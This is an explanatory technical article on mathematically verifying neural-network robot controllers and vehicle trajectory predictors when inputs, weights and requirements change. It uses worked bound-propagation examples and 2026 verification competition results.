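# Safety verification of learned robot controllers and vehicle trajectory predictors when inputs and users change

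## What is verified, and what can change after the check

Safety verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Robots and autonomous vehicles use neural networks as learned controllers, which turn measurements into commands for motors, brakes or steering, and as trajectory predictors, which use recent motion to forecast where a person or vehicle will move.

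A proof holds only for the inputs it covers and for the network as it was at the time of the proof. After deployment, cameras age, the weather changes, and some networks keep adapting to their users. Researchers have responded with proofs that are repeated during operation, proofs that cover a range of possible networks, statistical error bounds, and monitors that switch control to a simpler system. Safety standards, regulators and sometimes recalls address the problems these methods leave unsolved.

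### A controller and a predictor

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and keeps it a safe distance behind the car ahead. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. One of its test problems is a neural network version of this controller. The network takes five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed of the two cars. It outputs one number, the acceleration command, every tenth of a second.

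*Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that predicts the movement of a person assembling a desktop computer beside a robot. A depth camera recorded the position of the person's right wrist about 20 times a second. The network used the last three positions to predict the next three, about 0.15 seconds of movement, so that the robot could plan its own motion around the hand.

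Both networks consist of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by factors called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the wrist predictor, as in many networks that researchers verify, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) gives 0.6 for the inputs 1 and 0.2, and zero for 0.2 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. For a given input, each of the 40 neurons in the wrist predictor's middle layer is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero), so in principle there are about a trillion on-off patterns. Geometry rules out many of them, but the size of that number helps explain why even a small network is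 hard to check completely.

### The specification

Write f for the network, X for the input set (all inputs that the proof has to cover) and Y for the set of allowed outputs. The specification is then

f(X) ⊆ Y,

which reads: every output that f can give for an input in X lies inside Y. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, write such a specification for a network that predicts human motion. Their X contains every run of three past velocities in which no component exceeds 1 and none changes by more than 0.1 between steps. Their Y requires predicted velocities below 5 and changes between predictions below 10.

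A proof of this specification rules out absurd forecasts but still allows wrong ones, such as a forecast that the hand will go left when it goes right. With these constants, the limit on changes is redundant, because two velocities that both stay below 5 in size can never differ by 10. How useful a proof is depends heavily on how tight Y is.

The cruise controller's requirement concerns distance, which the network does not output. In the scenario of Sasaki and colleagues, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or 52 metres in total at 30 metres per second. A proof therefore has to cover the closed loop of network and car through 50 rounds of command and movement, and f stands for that whole process. CORA, one of the competing tools, proved the requirement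 in about three seconds. The proof covers infinitely many starting situations, but only within a narrow range. The controlled car's speed starts between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, so the proof does not cover a car that starts at 31.

Verification also assumes particular equations of motion. In *NNV* (2020), which presents an earlier verification tool of that name, the developers trained a cruise-control network of the same size on a linear model of the car, and it worked well with that model. When they checked it against a nonlinear model, every result was unsafe. Worn brakes or a loaded trailer could similarly invalidate a proof, even if the network and its starting conditions stay the same.

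### When inputs, weights and requirements move

Wei and Liu let all three parts of the specification vary with time: the input set X(t), the network fᵗ and the set of allowed outputs Y(t).

Weather and light are the everyday causes of a changing X(t). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated, blurred camera images, and sensor mountings that wear and begin to vibrate. Wei and Liu's example is a picture that darkens slightly at every step.

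The network itself changes when it adapts to a particular person. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model of one person's movements may not fit another person, so their predictor keeps adjusting the 369 weights of its last layer while the person works. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (2022) similarly describes a traffic forecaster with a module that adjusts it to individual drivers.

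Requirements can also change. A robot that helps someone out of a chair may need to use less force after that person has an operation, even though its sensors and network have not changed. Hodge and colleagues list evolving user needs among the things that change an autonomous system's behaviour over its lifetime.

A change in the input set while the network stays fixed is called domain shift. A change in the weights after deployment is called a network update, and Wei and Liu's definition keeps the input set fixed. They hold the requirement Y constant in both cases and have no separate term for a change in Y alone, though their general formula allows for it. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, had already described much the same pair of changes from a car developer's point of view. When engineers discover unfamiliar inputs on the road, they enlarge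 the input set to include them and fine-tune the network, and either step can invalidate the earlier proof.

The old proof still applies if the input set X shrinks or the set of safe outputs Y grows. If X grows, Y shrinks or the weights change, the proof no longer applies as it stands, but the network may be as safe as before. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. A quick, conservative calculation shows that one neuron never exceeds 12, and the rest of the proof relies on that limit. When the inputs can reach 1.1, the same calculation gives 12.4, which is above the limit. A slower, exact calculation gives a maximum of only 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still holds and the network needs no repair. The quick calculation gives too high a figure because it adds the largest values of two earlier neurons that cannot both be large at once.

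### Proving everything in advance, or one moment at a time

Suppose the developers want a single proof before deployment that will hold whatever happens later. They do not know which inputs will coincide with which requirements, or what the weights will be by then, because all of this depends on data that arrive during operation. As Wei and Liu formulate it, they must show for every later moment t′ that

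fᵗ′(⋃ₜ X(t)) ⊆ ⋂ₜ Y(t).

The union ⋃ₜ X(t) contains every input that could occur at any time, and the intersection ⋂ₜ Y(t) contains only the outputs that are acceptable at all times. Every network that adaptation could produce must map each input in the union to an output in the intersection.

For a camera, the union comes close to the set of all possible images. The intersection can be a worse problem than a long computation, because it can be empty. If the chair robot must push with 40 to 60 newtons to support one user and with at most 20 to avoid hurting another, no force satisfies both limits. No network can then pass, even though a suitable network for either user would be easy to build. Future networks add to the difficulty, since the wrist predictor's 369 adjustable weights depend on future users. Network verification is hard even without these complications. Sasaki and colleagues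 note that it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Whether this rules out an advance proof depends on the application. A cruise controller has five inputs with known physical limits, so its developers may be able to choose generous input ranges, freeze the weights and prove the requirement once. Developers of an image network that keeps learning don't have such limits to rely on.

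At any one moment the task is much smaller:

fᵗ(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t).

For a camera, the check might cover the current image and small disturbances of it, with the current weights and the current user's limits. Wei and Liu require the check to succeed at every time step before any other part of the system uses the output. If it fails, the process has to stop until someone repairs the network, a problem they leave to later work.

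The smaller proof has a deadline. CORA takes three seconds to verify the cruise controller, which is acceptable offline but amounts to thirty control periods on the road. Wei and Liu's algorithms save time by reusing work from the previous step. However, even a fast step-by-step check cannot guarantee before departure that later checks will succeed. A car on a motorway cannot simply switch off its controller when a check fails, so a backup must be ready to drive.

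### Which inputs are possible, and how often they occur

Domain shift is a change in which inputs are possible, while distribution shift is a change in how often inputs occur in use compared with the training or calibration data. Writers on machine learning often use the terms interchangeably, which causes confusion here because the two changes weaken different kinds of evidence.

A cruise controller may have a safety proof that covers all gaps between 20 and 150 metres. In rush-hour traffic, short gaps become far more common. The proof still holds because the gaps stay within that range, but an error rate measured on quiet roads may now be badly wrong. If a faulty sensor instead reports a gap of 15 metres once in a million readings, the statistics hardly change, but the proof doesn't cover that reading.

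Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish several forms of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same, as when a drone's vision network is trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, some correct outputs become more or less common, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, the correct output for a given input changes, as when a drone's motors wear out and the same command produces less thrust. They add that a network can also fail without any shift, on rare inputs that the training data barely contained.

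A learned controller can itself cause a domain shift. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) analyses a network that learns from data gathered under an older controller and then takes over. Its commands lead the machine into a somewhat different mix of states from the one in the data. If the control loop is stable, the difference is bounded but not zero, so the statistics can change on the first day of use even if the environment stays the same. Wei and Liu's two categories, domain shifts and network updates, therefore overlap in a closed loop, because new weights can steer the machine into states that the old weights never reached.

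### What each kind of evidence covers

Developers can test a network in many trials, and for large systems they often have little choice. Corso, Moss and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that complexity often precludes formal verification. They review methods that search simulations for failures, look for the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure. A failure found this way is conclusive, but a search that finds none guarantees nothing by itself about inputs it did not try. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) also stress this limit in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, that testing can reveal the bugs in a program but can never show that there are none, because the possible inputs far outnumber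 any sample.

A worst-case proof guarantees an acceptable output for every input in X, including rare and untested ones, provided that the weights are the ones in the proof and the physical model is right. It gives no information about inputs outside X, not even that a slightly different input is probably fine.

A statistical guarantee also covers cases that developers have not tried, but it gives only a probability of safety across a population of cases. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) shows how to obtain one from trial runs. Developers draw N starting states independently from the distribution that the machine will meet in use, run the controller from each, and count the k runs that enter a forbidden state. The probability that a new run is safe then follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. If 1,000 runs produce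 no failures, developers can be 95 per cent confident that this probability is above 99.7 per cent. A controller that fails once in 10,000 starts would still complete such a trial without a failure about nine times in ten.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys a related method that uses past prediction errors to compute a bound that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The method works for any network, as long as the new case comes from the same distribution as the past ones. The 95 per cent is an average over cases, so it is not guaranteed for any particular pedestrian, and the cases where the error exceeds the bound may largely involve people who step into the road without warning.

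A statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof but can cover a larger operating region. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) reports statistically verified regions 6.14 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a pole balancing on a cart, and 224 times as large for a simulated quadrotor. At least some of that gain comes from accepting a small chance of failure, which a proof does not allow. The statistical guarantee also depends on how often each starting state occurs in use. If difficult starting states become more common, the stated probability no longer applies, but the proof for the smaller region still holds as long as the machine starts inside it and behaves as the model assumes.

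## Verifying a fixed network and the machine it steers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network with fixed weights meets a specification. Testing cannot cover infinitely many inputs, so the verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Consider the network

y = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x),

with inputs x from −5 to 3. The specification allows outputs from −2 to 12.

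Bound propagation passes the limits on x through the network layer by layer. The first neuron receives −2x, which lies between −6 and 10, so its output after ReLU lies between 0 and 10. The second neuron receives x itself, and its output lies between 0 and 3. Adding these limits puts y between 0 and 13. Since 13 is above the allowed 12, the calculation doesn't prove that y stays within its limit.

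It doesn't reveal a fault in the network either. In Cheng and Yan's example, the quick calculation adds the peaks of two neurons, but they can't peak together because the first peaks at x = −5 and the second at x = 3. The true reachable set is [0, 10]. The computed set, [0, 13], is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output and some impossible ones.

One remedy is branching, which means splitting the input set and bounding each part separately. Suppose the verifier splits it at −1:

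- For x from −5 to −1, the first neuron gives 2 to 10 and the second gives 0, so y lies in [2, 10].
- For x from −1 to 3, the first neuron gives 0 to 2 and the second gives 0 to 3, so y lies in [0, 5].

Both ranges lie within the allowed outputs, and the two parts cover every input, so the proof is complete. If time had run out after the first part, which is half of the input set, the verified share would have been 50 per cent.

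Splitting the input range helps because neurons stop switching on and off within a part. For x between −5 and −1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the network equals −2x and the bounds are exact.

Another remedy is to pass formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, a step known as linear relaxation. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

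αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line is −1.25x + 3.75 for the first neuron and 0.375x + 1.875 for the second. Their sum is −0.875x + 5.625, which is never more than 10 between −5 and 3. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0. This proves the requirement without any splitting, because both lines depend on the same x, which cannot be −5 and 3 at once.

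The choice of α can determine whether the proof succeeds. With α = 1 for both neurons, the lower bound becomes −2x + x = −x. At x = 3 that is −3, which is below the allowed −2, so the proof fails even though the bound is correct. α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that leads to a forbidden output. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, as the failed attempts above show.

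Branching can make a verifier for ReLU networks complete. Besides splitting the inputs, a verifier can treat "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" as separate cases. Once it has fixed each neuron as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. The two-neuron network has only two cases that matter, −2x for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Checking every case is impractical for larger networks such as the wrist predictor, which has a trillion conceivable on-off patterns.

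As Li and colleagues describe it, α,β-CROWN starts with methods that take little computation. It searches for a counterexample, then does one round of bound propagation, and starts branching only if neither settles the question. Halving the range of each of ten inputs once already produces 1,024 parts, so the program has to choose its splits carefully. One of its rules splits the input that contributes most to the variation in the current linear bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time. If the program reaches the time limit without an answer, it returns "unknown".

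The problem is still NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created a set of test problems by turning 100 logic formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, yet four verifiers solved all 100 problems in 2026. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

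### What verifiers solved in 2026

Those 100 problems come from the main yearly comparison of verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit, such as 20 seconds for a sentence classifier and 116 seconds for an aircraft controller. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

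α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 problems solved, or 94 per cent: 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without branching, managed 544 proofs. Some of that difference comes from networks on which SuperSimple gave no result at all, but branching clearly accounts for much of it.

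The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million, but size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier, though some of those problems let only a single pixel vary. It proved only 123 of 200 for two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Transformers use operations, such as multiplying intermediate results together, that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines.

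The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the set's designers had already removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples. ACT's result may be right, but the competition did little to test it. Verifiers do contain errors. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. As a possible future safeguard, they mention requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

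Several problem sets concern vehicles. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Nine tools also solved all 60 problems for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

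### Exact arithmetic and the computer on board

Most verifiers model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two processors, and a proof based on exact arithmetic may not hold for either.

This caused trouble in the competition's 50 problems on nonlinear adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT, another verifier, each reported 32 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 make 51, at least one problem must have received both verdicts. None of the three tools lost points, probably because of a new rule for borderline counterexamples. The organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the recomputed output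 misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output is itself rounded, so the rule makes borderline results repeatable but does not settle which one is right. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, can account for rounding. Developers can also leave a margin below the limit. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 10, so rounding errors of a few millionths could matter if the limit were exactly 10 but not with the actual limit of 12.

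### From the network to the closed loop

To bound what the machine will do, a verifier needs a model of the physics as well as bounds on the network's commands. It starts with the set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bounds the commands the network can give in those states. It then uses the physics model to bound the states the machine can reach one control period later, and repeats both steps from that new set.

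Each round can add over-approximation, and the next round takes the enlarged set as its input. Suppose a robot is within 1 metre of a line, and at every step its controller moves it halfway back to the line. The position x lies in [−1, 1] and the correction −0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5], as if the controller might push the robot away from the line. After ten such steps, the computed range extends almost 58 metres to each side, while the real robot is within a millimetre of the line.

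Better tools track how the correction depends on the position. In this example, they reduce x − 0.5x to 0.5x, which removes the false growth. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN for closed loops, combines its linear bounds on the network with polynomial descriptions of the motion. CORA also describes sets by polynomials, which preserve the dependence between quantities that vary together. With a real network, some error remains because linear bounds do not fit ReLU exactly.

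In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) contrast this step-by-step approach with methods that encode the network and the physics together as one large optimisation problem. The combined encoding is more precise but becomes too slow for systems with many state variables. Their method, FaBRIC, works both forwards and backwards. The backward analysis computes which earlier states could lead to an unsafe state. If none of these earlier states is a starting state, the system is safe. Running a network backwards is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output.

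### Five seconds of cruise control

The adaptive cruise control problem from ARCH-COMP26, the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, shows what such a proof covers. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. For each car, with speed v, acceleration a and commanded acceleration c, the physical model is

rate of change of position = v,
rate of change of v = a,
rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

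The last line means that the actual acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second, and that air drag slows the car.

At the start, the controlled car is 10 to 11 metres along the road and the lead car is 90 to 110 metres along it, so the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The required gap at the controlled car's starting speed is about 52 metres. The lead car starts slightly faster than the controlled car, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and then receives a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared.

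The controlled car would pass this test even if it only held its speed of 30.2 metres per second. Ignoring air drag, the lead car slows from 32 to 23 metres per second and covers 139.5 metres in the five seconds, while the controlled car would cover 151 metres. Even from the smallest starting gap, 67.5 metres would remain, well above the requirement, and the car would break the rule only after about 6.7 seconds. So the proof shows that the network does not accelerate dangerously when the lead car brakes, but the test ends before the network has to brake. A braking command of 2 metres per second squared is also gentle compared with an emergency stop.

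Each proof covers a range of only 0.2 metres per second in each car's starting speed, so developers would need 10,000 proofs to cover every pair of speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second. At three seconds per proof, CORA would take about nine hours, which is practical before a car goes on sale. But some proofs might fail or take longer, and the calculation assumes that both cars start with zero acceleration.

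### Results on twelve closed-loop problems

Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP26, all running on the same hardware. The table gives their verdicts and computing times. "Undecided" means a tool found neither a proof nor a violation, and a dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
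| Cart with rotating weight (3 controllers) | 3 proved, 2–9 s | 3 proved, 3–7 s | 2 proved, under 0.1 s | 3 proved, 0.1–66 s |
| Simple car model ("unicycle") | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | – | proved, 7 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 1 s | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 1 s | – | 2 proved, 2 violated, under 1 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated, under 0.1 s | proved, 4 s |
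| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 violated, 1 undecided, 6 s each | 1 violated, 1 s; 1 proved, 67 s | – | 1 violated, 0.4 s; 1 proved, 825 s |
| Airplane | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | – | violated, 2 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | conflicting reports | proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |
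| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | 2 proved, 2 s and 412 s | 2 proved, 22 s and 135 s | 1 proved, 33 s | 1 proved, 8 s |
| Pole on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – | – |

immrax is fast, but it solves a different problem. It assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the other tools model a command that stays constant until the next update. For the single pendulum this reverses the verdict. The aircraft results also depend on a simplification: the specification allows for several pilot reactions at each step, but the tools always assumed either the middle one or the worst one. For one starting climb rate, the system is safe with the middle reaction and unsafe with the worst.

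Over-approximation can grow quickly on the hardest problems. In CORA's simulations of spacecraft docking, the motion looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew so fast that the proof failed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft. This limit is nonlinear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squared coordinates. JuliaReach proved the requirement after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. The pole-on-a-cart problem requires 500 control steps in ten seconds. CORA's proof for it covers only 40 per cent of the original range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 per cent of the starting set.

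Training can make a network much easier to verify. In the navigation problem, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Developers trained one controller in the ordinary way and another on whole sets of uncertain states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and about two seconds to verify the set-trained one. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the set-trained controller.

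No controller in ARCH-COMP26 has more than a thousand neurons or twelve inputs, so closed-loop verification handles far smaller networks than the verification of isolated networks does. The set of solved problems barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became considerably faster.

### Proofs for unlimited time

A driver needs the cruise controller to be safe for the whole trip. Each added step of analysis takes time and can enlarge the computed set, so adding steps will not prove this. Proofs for unlimited time instead use an invariant set, which is a set of states that the machine cannot leave once it enters. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the machine is safe forever.

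The robot near its line is an easy example. Its controller turns every position in [−1, 1] into one in [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside the original range. The same is true at every later step, so one calculation covers all time. The bounds still have to be tight enough, because the crude result of [−1.5, 1.5] would not have proved that the robot stays inside [−1, 1].

A barrier function describes such a set with a formula. For the robot, take B(x) = x² − 1, which is zero or negative exactly when x lies in [−1, 1]. The verifier has to show that if B is at most zero now, it will still be at most zero after the next step. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN need a box-shaped input set, but the invariant set of a real machine usually has curved edges. For conditions of this type, Li and colleagues describe checking a larger box around the set. The verifier then has to show that every state in the box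 either lies outside the invariant set or satisfies the condition.

VNN-COMP 2026 contained 12 problems of this kind, with two to six state variables. Three tools solved them all, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Another 80 problems concerned a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step, which shows that a machine settles into its target state. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these 80. To keep the problem simple for verifiers, the designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore hold for that network, and someone would have to bound its error before applying them to the real aircraft.

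Finding a suitable invariant set is often the hardest part. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse sets that control engineers have already worked out. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists all the safe commands in each state. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking but allows holding speed or accelerating only under certain conditions. A single proof, done in a theorem prover, shows that any controller that obeys the envelope avoids a collision indefinitely.

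The verifier then only has to show that, for every state in the invariant set, the network's command is one the envelope allows. This check involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the car through thousands of steps, and over-approximation cannot build up.

The conditions are usually nonlinear, though. A car that closes in on another at speed v and can brake at rate B needs v²/(2B) metres to stop closing in. If it holds its speed for T seconds before braking, it needs another vT metres. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a new command every 0.1 seconds, the total is 11 metres. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to handle the squared terms. Mosaic approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear pieces, runs an ordinary verifier,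 and checks any counterexample against the exact formula. Using both methods, they proved that an aircraft collision avoidance network is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and they listed all the regions where it fails in unsafe scenarios.

The cruise control proof covers unlimited time, but it assumes that the car in front always drives at a constant speed and that the controlled car carries out each command without delay, can always brake at rate B, and receives a new command at least every T seconds. The proof no longer applies if the road is icy or the car in front brakes. The five-second proof in ARCH-COMP26 includes a braking lead car and a delayed response, but it requires a larger gap and covers only 50 commands. Engineers could design an envelope for a braking lead car, but it would require longer gaps. Both proofs assume that the network receives the true distance and speed,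 whereas a real car has to estimate them with a radar or a camera.

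## Specifying the sensor inputs a proof must cover

A few number ranges describe the cruise controller's input set. A controller that steers by camera receives an image, so its proof has to cover every image the camera could deliver.

### Why no formula lists the images

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) considers the requirement that a network recognise a car 5 metres ahead in every image that shows one. Each image depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, as well as the distance, and nobody has an equation that covers all the combinations. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) likewise finds no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might receive.

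A proof cannot usefully cover every possible image, because no sensible requirement would hold for all of them. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ versions, and nearly all of them look like static. Developers need a set that leaves out the static but keeps every image the camera could produce.

### Boxes around pixel values

The simplest input set contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of one recorded image by at most a small amount ε. The verifier passes these pixel ranges through the network as it would pass ranges of speed. This works even for very large networks, such as the biggest image classifier in VNN-COMP 2026.

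Such a proof covers one recorded image and its near copies. It assumes that real disturbances change no pixel by more than ε. This is reasonable for faint electronic noise, but raindrops, glare and mud can change some pixels completely and leave others unchanged. A slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*.

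Enlarging the box does not solve the problem, because boxes around images that require different actions can overlap. If black is 0 and white is 1, a box with ε = 0.5 around any image contains the grey image with every pixel at 0.5. Suppose the network must brake for every image in the box around a picture of a parked car, and keep going for every image in the box around a picture of an empty road. Both boxes contain the grey image, so no network can meet both requirements.

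A box of allowed pixel values describes even simple dimming poorly. If the light halves, a pixel at 0.8 falls to 0.4 and a pixel at 0.1 falls to 0.05. A single scaling factor describes this change, but a box wide enough to include it also includes images in which each pixel brightens or darkens independently.

Pixel noise is still useful for finding faults. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier search that found noise sequences that could steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues add that the search gives no guarantee and misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

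### Objects that move in known ways

Estornell and colleagues set limits on how objects can move and calculate the pixel ranges from those limits. One of their test systems is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The starting set might allow angles of 45 to 50 degrees for the first link and 10 to 13 degrees for the second. The developers divide the image into a background and two links, and specify how each link turns and shifts as the angles change.

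A program called DeepG then computes an upper and a lower bound for each pixel of each object, as linear functions of the object's movement. The next step blends the objects into one picture. For a single object on a background, the rule is

pixel = (1 − α) × background + α × object,

where α is the share of the pixel that the object covers. If a black link covers between 20 and 60 per cent of a pixel on a white background, the pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8. These pixel bounds then serve as the controller's input in an ordinary step-by-step analysis of the closed loop.

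The tests used Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, each with a six-layer controller and colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The method gave useful bounds several steps ahead, although they loosened with time, especially for Acrobot's second link. The experiments did not go on to prove a safety requirement.

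The bounds hold for every state in the starting set, provided that the scene contains only these objects and they move only in the specified ways. A simple simulator meets these conditions because it draws its images by such rules. On a road, unexpected objects appear, and rain can't be described by a parameter such as the angle of a link. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real use would need a further guarantee connecting the simulation to the real world.

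A shift in camera position is easier to describe than rain. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional scene made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs. For a continuous range of camera positions and angles, the method computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value. Developers could use these bounds to cover, for example, a camera mounting that has slipped by up to a centimetre, as long as the reconstructed scene matches the real one. The bounds become loose when it is uncertain which blobs are in front of others.

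### Networks that generate the images

Katz and colleagues trained a generative network to produce runway images like those from a camera on an aircraft's wing. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables, which represent everything else that changes the image. They fed these images into the taxiing network. The combined network has only the generator's four inputs, whereas the taxiing network alone has 128, one for each pixel of an 8 by 16 image.

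The proof divides the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounds the steering command for each cell. It covers every state in a cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the computed set of possible positions shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

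This guarantee holds for the images the generator can produce. The training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. To check the generator, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. The images this excluded can't be described in physical terms, since 0.8 does not correspond to any particular amount of shadow or fog.

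Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to a car that must stop before an obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With grey images and 20 commands a second, they proved 2,669 cells safe, found unsafe runs in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Much of this uncertainty came from rounding each result up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres between commands, but the calculation could place it anywhere in the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide.

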